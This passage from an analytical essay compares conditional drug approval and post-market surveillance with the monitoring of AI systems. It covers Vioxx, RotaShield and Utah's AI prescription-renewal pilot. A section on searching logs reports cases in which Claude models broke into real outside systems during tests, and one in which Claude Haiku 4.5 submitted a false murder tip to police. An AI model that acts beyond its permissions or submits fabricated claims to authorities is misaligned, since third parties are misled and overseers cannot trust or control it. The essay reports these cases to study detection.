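| Hayes: 46 US cancer uses, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues: 166 US cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Ronnebaum: US, all diseases, 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| European Medicines Agency: 30 EU drugs, 2006–2016 | 37% | 7% | 57% |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues: 26 EU cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

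### What "none revoked" means

A regulator that never revokes a permission may have chosen well or may be unwilling to enforce its conditions. There is some evidence that the EU chose well. In the same ten years, 22 other drugs failed to get conditional authorisation, and for 19 of them the agency's experts thought the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Half of the 30 drugs that did get it already had results from at least one late-stage trial.

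There is also some evidence that regulators are reluctant to withdraw conditionally approved drugs. The maker of Translarna, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, finished the required study, but the results did not confirm that the benefits outweighed the risks. In November 2016 the agency's experts recommended that the company do another study, and the drug stayed on the market.

All 11 European drugs that had reached a verdict were converted to full approval, but that is too few to show that Europe's drugs were better or its enforcement weaker. The United States has had about 14 withdrawals for every 60 conversions. If each European drug had faced the same odds, there was about a 10% chance that all 11 would convert.

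Counting revocations also misses the other ways a permission can end. Each permission lasts only a year, so the EU can decline to renew it, as it did in December 2023 with belantamab mafodotin, a drug for multiple myeloma. A company can also give up the permission. Lartruvo, for soft tissue sarcoma, got conditional authorisation in 2016 after a single early trial in which patients lived longer. The company had to deliver a larger, blinded trial by January 2020. The trial enrolled 509 patients, the company reported the first results a year early, and the drug left the market because it did not work. Manellari and colleagues count this as a withdrawal, but it is one of the clearest successes of the European scheme, because patients got a drug that looked promising while the company tested it properly, and the drug was removed when it failed.

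### Aducanumab and Ocaliva

Two American cases went less well, for opposite reasons. In the first, the FDA's advisory committee voted against regular approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, because the trials had not shown convincingly that patients benefited. The FDA then gave the drug accelerated approval in June 2021 based on a surrogate measure, the removal of amyloid plaque from the brain, and three committee members resigned. Biogen had already measured how patients fared, with poor results, so it is unclear what a confirmatory study would have added.

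Medicare, the government's health insurance programme for older Americans, set a condition that the drug regulator had not. It decided to cover this type of Alzheimer's drug only if researchers collected more evidence about whether it helped patients.

In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. Eight years later the confirmatory study failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused to convert the approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, because patients taking it had done better than untreated patients outside the trial. In 2025 the agency found further safety problems and asked the company, Intercept, to withdraw the drug, which it did. Kaltenboeck and colleagues call it an open question whether patients should have kept access during that last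 year, but the eight years of unconfirmed approval before it are harder to defend.

### The 2022 reform

Government inspectors reported in 2022 that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory studies, and that 35 of those studies had missed their original completion date. That December, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory study to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Under FDA guidance, a study is under way if it has a realistic completion date, shows progress towards it and has started enrolling patients.

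The main reason to start the confirmatory study early is that once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory study was already running at conditional approval, and 5.6 years if it was not.

The reform will probably not close that gap entirely. Companies with strong drugs may be more willing to start their studies early, and the reform will not make weaker drugs more effective. Part of the gap also arises simply because some studies start earlier. A four-year study that begins a year before approval ends three years after it, even if it recruits no faster. Patients still benefit from the earlier start because they spend less time taking a drug whose benefit is unconfirmed, provided the FDA does not delay approval while the company starts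 its study.

There is little direct evidence of the law's effects so far, because most of the approvals it covers are too recent. The clearest case is Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. Its maker fought the withdrawal, which the FDA completed seven months after proposing it. The two earlier contested withdrawals, of Avastin for breast cancer and of Makena for preventing premature birth, took 11 and 30 months. The law cannot explain all of the rise in withdrawals of cancer drugs, because the FDA had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress passed it.

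The FDA can also make an exception and let a company start its confirmatory study after approval. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The company had planned to fund the study by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, which entitles the holder to a faster review of another drug. If it needed that money, it could hardly have started the study before approval. The FDA let it begin enrolling patients in early 2026. Requiring the study to start first might have kept the drug from being approved at all, which would be a withholding error if Forzinity works.

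### What doctors did after bad results

A failed study can protect patients before the regulator acts if doctors pay attention to it. Catherine Hwang and colleagues examined insurance records for four cancer uses whose approval was withdrawn, although the drugs stayed on sale for other uses. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that the negative results came between 12 and 113 months after approval, and formal withdrawal up to 47 months after that.

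Prescriptions for three of the four drugs had been rising before the bad results. Afterwards, use of romidepsin fell by 344 per million patients, idelalisib by 63 and atezolizumab for breast cancer by 28. Doctors may have prescribed less because they read the results or because insurers stopped paying. The researchers could not separate these causes, and they studied only people with commercial insurance.

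Use did not always fall to zero. Some doctors had a reason to keep prescribing romidepsin, which showed signs of working in certain subtypes of the cancer. The quick response is encouraging, but it can only come after there is a result, which took more than nine years for the slowest of the four uses.

### The years of life gained

Defenders of accelerated approval point to the patients who would have died waiting. Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* estimates that early access to 69 cancer treatments approved between 2006 and 2022 gave American patients 263,000 extra years of life. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions, and counts about 911,000 patients.

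Naci and colleagues criticise this estimate because the drug industry sponsored it, it leaves out 47% of the eligible uses, and it relies partly on trials without random assignment. Their own study covers only Medicare patients and 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. They used insurance claims to estimate how many people took each drug before conversion or withdrawal, and trial results to estimate how much longer those people lived. They estimated that 178,708 patients gained a total of 76,164 years of life.

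The two estimates are closer than they look. The industry's figure is about three and a half months gained per patient, and Naci and colleagues' is about five. The drugs contributed unevenly to these gains. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, account for 68% of the years gained, while 41 of the 90 uses produced no gain and four seem to have shortened lives. About 30,000 patients, or 17%, took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and by 2020 the share had reached 26%.

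Estimates for a single disease can differ widely. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* estimates that the scheme added nearly 160,000 years of life in breast cancer alone. It attributes 55% of that gain to people with commercial insurance or Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which leaves up to 72,000 years for Medicare patients. Naci and colleagues put the gain for Medicare patients with breast cancer at 1,648 years. Different drugs and dates may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that at least one of the models is badly wrong.

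Even the critics' total is a large gain, and refusing all 90 uses until the confirmatory studies were finished would have been a serious withholding error. Their total leaves out harm from side effects where a drug had no confirmed benefit, as well as any improvement in quality of life. The case for stricter conditions is that they could keep most of the gain while fewer people spend years on drugs that do not lengthen lives. Most of the gain could be kept because the three approvals that matter most were for drugs that did lengthen lives.

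### What makes a condition bind

Starting the study before release is the simplest safeguard, and it is most useful where release makes the study harder. This could also happen with an AI system. If every hospital in a region adopts a diagnostic system at once, researchers have no similar hospitals left for comparison. A regulator who wants a comparison group has to arrange it before approving the system.

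A deadline is binding when missing it has an automatic consequence. In the United States, the FDA has to act to remove a drug, so delay favours the company. In Europe, conditional approval ends unless the company applies to renew it, but the agency can keep renewing it while the studies are late. Japan is stricter with regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells. According to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*, their conditional approval ends automatically if the company has not won standard approval within the allotted time. That protects patients from endless extensions, but it could also remove a good treatment because its trial recruited patients slowly. A regulator could allow one extension if it had to publish the reason.

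Strict terms may also deter companies from seeking conditional approval. BioCentury's *Fewer obligations, increased uptake of Europe's conditional approval pathway* (2021) reports a belief that yearly renewals and tight deadlines initially led companies to prefer the standard route. A short list of essential studies is better than a long one. The EU once imposed 16 obligations on a single cancer drug, but by the mid-2010s it was asking for one to four.

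The study also has to measure an outcome that matters. For cancer drugs, that means survival or quality of life, and a regulator who accepts another surrogate still doesn't know whether the drug improves either. For the driving systems in the earlier examples, the study would have to count deaths and injuries separately for occupants and pedestrians, because a total would hide System B's extra pedestrian deaths.

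Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw a product, which is partly a political problem. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA abruptly demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The treatment had failed its main confirmatory test, but parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency allowed it again for boys who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues blame part of the uproar on the FDA's decision to bypass its usual procedure. A regulator would be in a stronger position if it announced at approval which results would lead to withdrawal, before anyone depended on the product.

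Financial incentives can also help get these studies finished. Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare should pay less for a drug until its maker has shown a benefit. A company that earns the full price from the first day loses little by finishing its study late, and may lose a lot if the study finds no benefit.

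## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

Even a completed confirmatory study may be too small or too short to reveal a rare harm, so regulators keep collecting evidence of harm while people use the product. This is called *post-market surveillance*. If it works, a regulator can approve a system despite some doubts and correct a mistaken approval later. The record with drugs gives some idea of how long that correction might take.

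In a 2017 study in the journal JAMA (abstract reprinted by katheride in *Hot Topics*), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new black-box warnings and public safety communications from the FDA. Of these drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years.

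Drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many events as other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21). Their early trials tend to be smaller and shorter, which leaves more harms to discover afterwards. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many events, which fits what Carpenter and colleagues found. But only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the 32% is not a rate of release errors, and it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

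The more recent *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a much higher rate, but it counts additions to a label's ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not. It found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. Most of these actions were additions to ordinary warnings. On Downing and colleagues' narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event.

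### Voluntary reports

The older of the two main methods relies on doctors and patients to report suspected harms. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year, according to ReachMD, and in 2026 it began merging its databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and food into one. Analysts look for a harm that makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. If liver failure accounts for 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of those about all other drugs, the difference is worth investigating.

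This is an inexpensive way to monitor a whole country, and it can reveal a harm that nobody anticipated. But most harms go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even very severe reactions are often missed. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a frequently fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them.

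Reports also do not show how many people took the drug, so analysts can't calculate a rate from them alone. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib* adds that media coverage can inflate the number of reports, and that many reports omit the patient's age or dose.

### Searches of health records

The second method uses records that exist whether or not anyone suspects the drug. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build such a system, now called Sentinel. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes its use of insurance claims for more than 100 million people. The data stay with the insurers and health systems, which arrange them in a common format so the same program can run on all of them. The program might count hospital admissions for heart attack among people who started a new painkiller and among similar people who started an older one. Because it counts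 users as well as harms, it can compare the rates in the two groups.

Insurance claims show only what patients were treated for, so a harm that never leads to treatment does not appear in them. Claims also often contain little clinical detail. They may lack the test result that would identify a harm, or facts such as smoking that could explain why one group had more heart attacks. Missing details like these are among the most common reasons Sentinel's data were insufficient to answer a safety question.

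Sentinel is also best at checking for harms that somebody already suspects. Researchers have tried to search health records for unsuspected harms, but *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* warns that success in finding well-known harms may not carry over to new ones, because people report and record a harm differently once it is established. *Active surveillance for the safety and effectiveness of health products for COVID-19* reviewed 13 systems used to actively look for harms during the pandemic and found no formal assessment of their reliability.

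### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published in 2000, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo.

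Voluntary reports were unlikely to establish whether Vioxx was causing harm. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would expect 0.75 events a year, instead of 0.39 without it, and could not notice the difference. Many of the patients were also at an age when heart attacks are common, so the doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

Health records were more useful. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues studied 1.4 million patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente and found a higher risk of serious heart disease with Vioxx, especially at high doses. They estimated that the drug had led to 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States. They published this in 2005, after the drug's withdrawal, though much of the data had existed for years.

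### RotaShield

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which gives young children severe diarrhoea. It caused a rare and distinctive harm called intussusception, in which one part of a baby's bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The FDA licensed the vaccine in August 1998, and by early July 1999 the voluntary reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. Twelve of the 15 babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

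Chance alone could have explained the number of reports, since doctors had given about 1.5 million doses and roughly 15 cases would have been expected in the week after a dose. But officials knew that they normally hear of only a fraction of cases. They also had reason to investigate because five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies in the trials had developed the condition. Quick studies in California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, and the government recommended suspending vaccination that July. The maker withdrew RotaShield in October, a little over a year after it was licensed. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated babies.

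The surveillance succeeded, but what followed is harder to defend. Rotavirus killed a few dozen American children a year, but about 440,000 children worldwide, or roughly one in 300. If the vaccine had prevented half of these deaths, vaccinating a million children at average risk would have saved about 1,700 lives and caused about 100 cases of intussusception. Even if every case had been fatal for lack of a surgeon, the vaccine would have saved 17 lives for each one lost. Poorer countries were still unwilling to use a vaccine that the United States had withdrawn. Its successors reached the market between 2004 and 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 babies each, and the World Health Organization did not recommend rotavirus vaccination for every country until 2009.

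This was arguably a withholding error, but the case is open to dispute. Nobody had shown that RotaShield worked well in the poorest countries, where later vaccines protected a smaller share of children than in rich countries, and its maker might not have supplied it cheaply. But the American decision was based on conditions in the United States. A country with plenty of radiologists could likewise withdraw a scan-reading system for good reasons, and clinics elsewhere that have no radiologist might then lose it too.

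### Logs, and whether anyone searches them

AI systems can record their own decisions, which solves some of the problems with drug reports. A company that logs every trip or scan knows how often people used the system and does not depend on a busy doctor to send a report. But a log may not show what happened next. If a system calls a scan clear and misses a tumour, the evidence may appear a year later in another hospital's files.

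Someone also has to search the logs. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to SecurityWeek, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation investigating the incidents, the company found a batch of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web.

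In October Anthropic disclosed a case that took less time to find but is more revealing. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

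Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had the tip in their records the whole time, but the website had marked it as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company called. An officer who had read it would have seen an anonymous tip with no sign that an AI model had written it, so only the company could have detected the problem.

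Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases "had minimal real-world impact", which seems fair, since nobody acted on the tip. Bot Mutiny notes that the company has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. Those tests show that the tools recognise faults the company already knows about but, as with searches of health records, they give less evidence of how well the tools would find a new one.

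### A doubled risk in a small group

Even with complete logs, an analyst can miss a raised risk of harm if too few people have been harmed so far. Suppose a system harms members of a small group of users at twice the normal rate. The analyst compares the number of members harmed with the number expected at the normal rate. If the expected number is 10, an alarm set to go off at 16 will catch a doubled risk about 84% of the time, and will go off by chance about 5% of the time when the risk is normal. If the expected number is only 5, an alarm with a similarly low false alarm rate will miss a doubled risk nearly half the time.

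Ten expected events in 5% of users means 200 among all users. Doubling the risk for that 5% raises the total only to 210, and chance routinely moves a count of 200 by about 14 in either direction, so the total doesn't help find the fault. The table shows how long it would take to reach 200 events.

| Event counted | Rate | Use needed for 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo crashes with any injury | 0.67 per million miles | About 300 million miles |
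| Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 in 271 million miles | About 18 billion miles |
| Deaths in the invented driving example | 40 a year | 5 years |

Waymo's whole record up to June 2026 is therefore slightly too short to detect a doubled risk of injury in such a group, and far too short for serious injuries. In the invented example, ten more members of the group would have died by the time the regulator could be fairly sure. Getting enough data was easier with Vioxx. At the placebo rate in the last trial, ten events would be expected among about 1,300 patients taking the drug for a year, and millions took it. The difficulty with Vioxx was finding a fair comparison.

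These figures assume the regulator is watching one group and knows its normal rate of harm. With 20 groups of this size, each with its own alarm at 16, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. Raising the threshold to 21 cuts that to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of noticing a doubled risk in any one group from 84% to 44%. Detecting a 50% increase in risk takes about three times as many events as detecting a doubling.

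Counting events that are more common than injuries would reduce the number of miles needed. If cars pass cyclists too closely 100 times as often as they injure them, 3 million miles could be enough instead of 300 million. But close passes are only a surrogate measure for injuries.

### Systems that keep changing

A company may update an AI system every month, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same while it is on sale. If a system causes 200 injuries a year and the analyst counts each monthly version separately, each version has about 17 injuries, and a group that makes up 5% of users has fewer than one per version. Pooling the versions gives larger counts but may hide a bad update for months. One compromise is to pool versions that differ only slightly and restart the count after a change to the moral specification, such as a new rule about how closely to pass cyclists.

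Performance can also decline without any update, because the world around the system changes. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates a model that predicts patients' risk of an illness. Over 12 months, the model's ability to rank patients from low to high risk hardly changed. But its *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and how often patients actually fall ill, got steadily worse after the fourth month, and the average error rose from 2 percentage points to 12. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this decline, which tracking calibration would have revealed by month six. The month depends on a threshold that Chakraborty chose, but the general point fits real warning systems for sepsis, some of which underestimated patients' risk when the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital.

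Researchers have done little work on whether the evidence used to validate AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, stays valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating such systems and found that only 14 were mainly about this question, compared with 105 about the systems' behaviour.

### Faults that injure nobody

Regulators can detect a change in risk if they have enough injury data, but they have to monitor something else to find moral faults that cause no recorded injury. For example, if a therapy model soothes a patient at the wrong moment, the patient may enjoy the session and recommend it to friends. The patient may also stay ill for longer, but nobody would think to report the model for that.

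Monitoring can naturally start with outcomes for each group, including waiting times and refusals of service as well as injuries. A driverless taxi company could use its logs to measure how often it turns down trips from poor neighbourhoods. For some groups, though, collecting the data is intrusive. To learn whether its cars endanger wheelchair users, a company would have to count the wheelchair users they pass, which means classifying strangers by disability. The German commission's ban on distinguishing people by physical condition applies to how a car behaves in a crash, so it wouldn't forbid counting people afterwards, but many people might still object.

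When a doctor overrides a system's recommendation, the disagreement is also worth recording. A low override rate is ambiguous because doctors may agree with the system or may have stopped checking it. A hospital can find out which by planting wrong recommendations in a safe test. If staff catch 60% of the planted mistakes and have overridden 30 real ones, the system has probably made about 50, assuming that real mistakes are as easy to spot. This estimate works for clear errors. For disputed choices, the direction of the overrides matters more, for example if doctors repeatedly reject advice to discharge elderly patients early.

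Complaints can reveal wrongs that nobody thought to measure. The pedestrian in San Francisco who disliked how a Waymo accelerated behind him had a real complaint about its moral specification that no crash database would include. Passengers can complain through an app, but pedestrians and cyclists need some other way to identify the car and reach the company. Complaints are also a poor guide to how common a fault is, since people with time and confidence are more likely to make them.

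An audit of contested decisions avoids that bias. The auditor takes a random sample of cases in which the specification made a difference, such as when a car had to choose between waiting behind a cyclist and squeezing past. For each case, reviewers decide whether the car followed its published rules and, separately, whether the rules gave an acceptable result. If the car broke its rules, the system does not do what its makers intended. If cyclists and passengers among the reviewers disagree about whether the result was acceptable, the audit has measured a moral disagreement but can't resolve it. It can still show how often the disputed rule affects a decision, which the regulator needs to know to estimate the moral loss.

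The sample has to come from the logs, not from complaints or crashes, and someone other than the company should draw it. A company that draws its own sample could leave out awkward cases, or might overlook a batch by accident, as Anthropic did.

### What companies have to report

American rules on driverless cars concentrate on crashes. Under the federal road safety agency's standing order, as amended in 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. It reports less serious crashes monthly. These reports provided the data for the safety comparisons for Waymo, but they would not show that a car regularly frightens cyclists without touching them.

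Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring system that illegally discriminated would count even if it injured nobody. But the provider must first recognise the breach, and a choice that is lawful but morally disputed does not count as an incident.

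Neither article has much effect yet, because both depend on a system being classed as high-risk. Amendments the EU agreed in 2026 moved the start of that classification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and set it at 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Driverless cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law. The EU's device regulation already imposes binding surveillance duties for medical devices, as Mirto and colleagues note. In the United States, final FDA guidance lets makers of AI devices get planned updates approved in advance, but the agency's guidance on managing the devices throughout their life is still a draft.

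A duty to monitor systems after release also needs enforcement. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of post-approval studies the FDA required are behind schedule.

Recalls of medical AI devices give some evidence of what monitoring after release finds. In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. Recalled software is often corrected and kept in use.

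These recalls came much sooner than most safety events for drugs, probably because hospital staff can often see that a measurement is wrong. The same staff would struggle to notice a device that misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients, so the lack of a recall for the other 94% of devices does not show that they are all safe. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices without a central way to track how they perform in use, and has only just commissioned one.

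## Conditional release of AI systems in practice

Three American cases from 2026 show how governments now attach conditions to the release of AI systems. Utah phased in a chatbot that renews prescriptions. California kept Waymo's cars off freeways but let them continue serving cities. The federal government handled the most capable language models with much less visible procedure. The cases can be compared by what the developer had shown before release, what conditions applied, who checked, and what led officials to tighten the conditions.

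### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular legal requirements for a company that wants to test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement to do this for Doctronic, a telehealth company. Since January 2026, patients have been able to ask Doctronic's chatbot to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a human clinician has already prescribed the drug. About 190 drugs qualify, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but not controlled substances or injections.

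The published contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the renewal procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the drug and dose against a national record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

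The state's licensing division promised not to treat these renewals as unlawful practice, but patients keep their right to sue. Unlike accelerated approval for drugs, the permission expires automatically after 12 months unless the office extends it, which it can do once, for up to 12 more months. The office can also end the permission at any time for any reason.

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study, co-authored by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But the study tested how well the system diagnosed new complaints, whereas Utah was permitting it to renew prescriptions, which requires judging whether a drug the patient has taken for years still suits them. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*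 (2026) summarises a critique in JAMA Health Forum that called the pre-launch evidence limited.

The main safeguard is therefore review by doctors, which becomes lighter in three phases. A second company, Nolla Health, started on a similar plan in the autumn.

| Review by a doctor | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
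| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10%, reviewed monthly | A sample, reviewed weekly |

These numbers are small for detecting rare harms. If none of Doctronic's first 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. With no harm among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the upper limit would be 0.24%.

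The third phase would also miss many harmful renewals. Suppose the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten were harmful. A 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. The reviewing doctor would then have to recognise that the renewal was harmful.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor. It sets no score that the system must reach. The office can hold the company in the first phase indefinitely, but outsiders can't tell what result would justify moving to the next phase or end the pilot.

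### What the first five months showed

Reports differ on how often doctors agreed with the system. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives 91%, while Marginal Revolution's blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives 97%. Both figures come from the state's own data sheet. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that 91% is the share of recommended renewals that the first doctor approved. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor looked at the case. The 97% figure is the share that at least one of the two approved.

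Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first doctor approved about 66 of the 72. The second doctor sided with the system on about four of the other six, leaving two that neither would approve yet. Of the 28 passed on, doctors agreed that about 19 needed a doctor and thought the other nine could have gone through.

The 91% is the better guide, because approval by either of two doctors is an easy test to pass. If each doctor independently rejected one renewal in five, 96% of renewals would still get at least one approval. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, makes the more useful claim that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned.

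Both figures also measure agreement, not harm. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. About three months into the pilot, officials wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

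On the same page, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measures of benefit to later phases. That order is sensible for protecting patients, but it meant the state did not yet know what it would lose by stopping.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the service went live. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), quotes their chair, Alan Smith,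 describing the state's attitude as "you don't have a say in it".

The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), points out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so patients were getting the usual standard of care. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the office had adopted a number of the many changes they suggested. Officials invited the board to review the data as it came in and to help vet future proposals.

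The reply is convincing about the first phase. With a doctor approving everything, the risk of a release error was low, and suspension would have taken away a service while preventing little harm. The reply is much less convincing about the third phase, which was the board's concern. The state could only answer that it would not go that far unless the earlier phases proved safe, and it had not said what evidence would show that. American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and students, wrote to the board in June urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

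The first phase also shows that a system can be useful before anyone trusts it to work alone. Patients get a quick renewal, and a doctor catches mistakes. Moving past this phase mainly saves doctors' time, which is scarce in rural Utah. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients than today. As long as there are enough doctors to check the renewals, patients lose little by keeping the review.

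### A careful doctor or an ordinary one

Two weeks after the board's letter described what a doctor ought to do before renewing a prescription, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied with its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which describes what often happens in practice. The memo considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record, which contains test results and doctors' notes that a list of past prescriptions lacks. The office points out that doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with limited review, that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Requiring the full record would therefore hold the AI system to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet.

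The same dispute arises over whether to compare a driverless car with an average driver or a careful one. The office has chosen the right comparison for deciding whether release would reduce harm, but has hardly any data for it. According to the memo, precise national figures on how closely doctors review each renewal are limited. The pilot's published results include no matching review of ordinary doctors' renewals, so they can't show whether the system does better or worse than the doctors it would replace.

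The memo also acknowledges that its comparisons are imperfect. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. Past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

To show the harm that refusal could do, the office cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. That number is far too large for this purpose. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. That share would be 37,500 deaths, of which about 375 would be in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population. Some of those patients can't afford the drug, and others need one that is not on the list. The pilot could therefore prevent only a fraction of those 375 deaths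 a year, but failing to prevent even 20 would be a serious loss if the system does no comparable harm.

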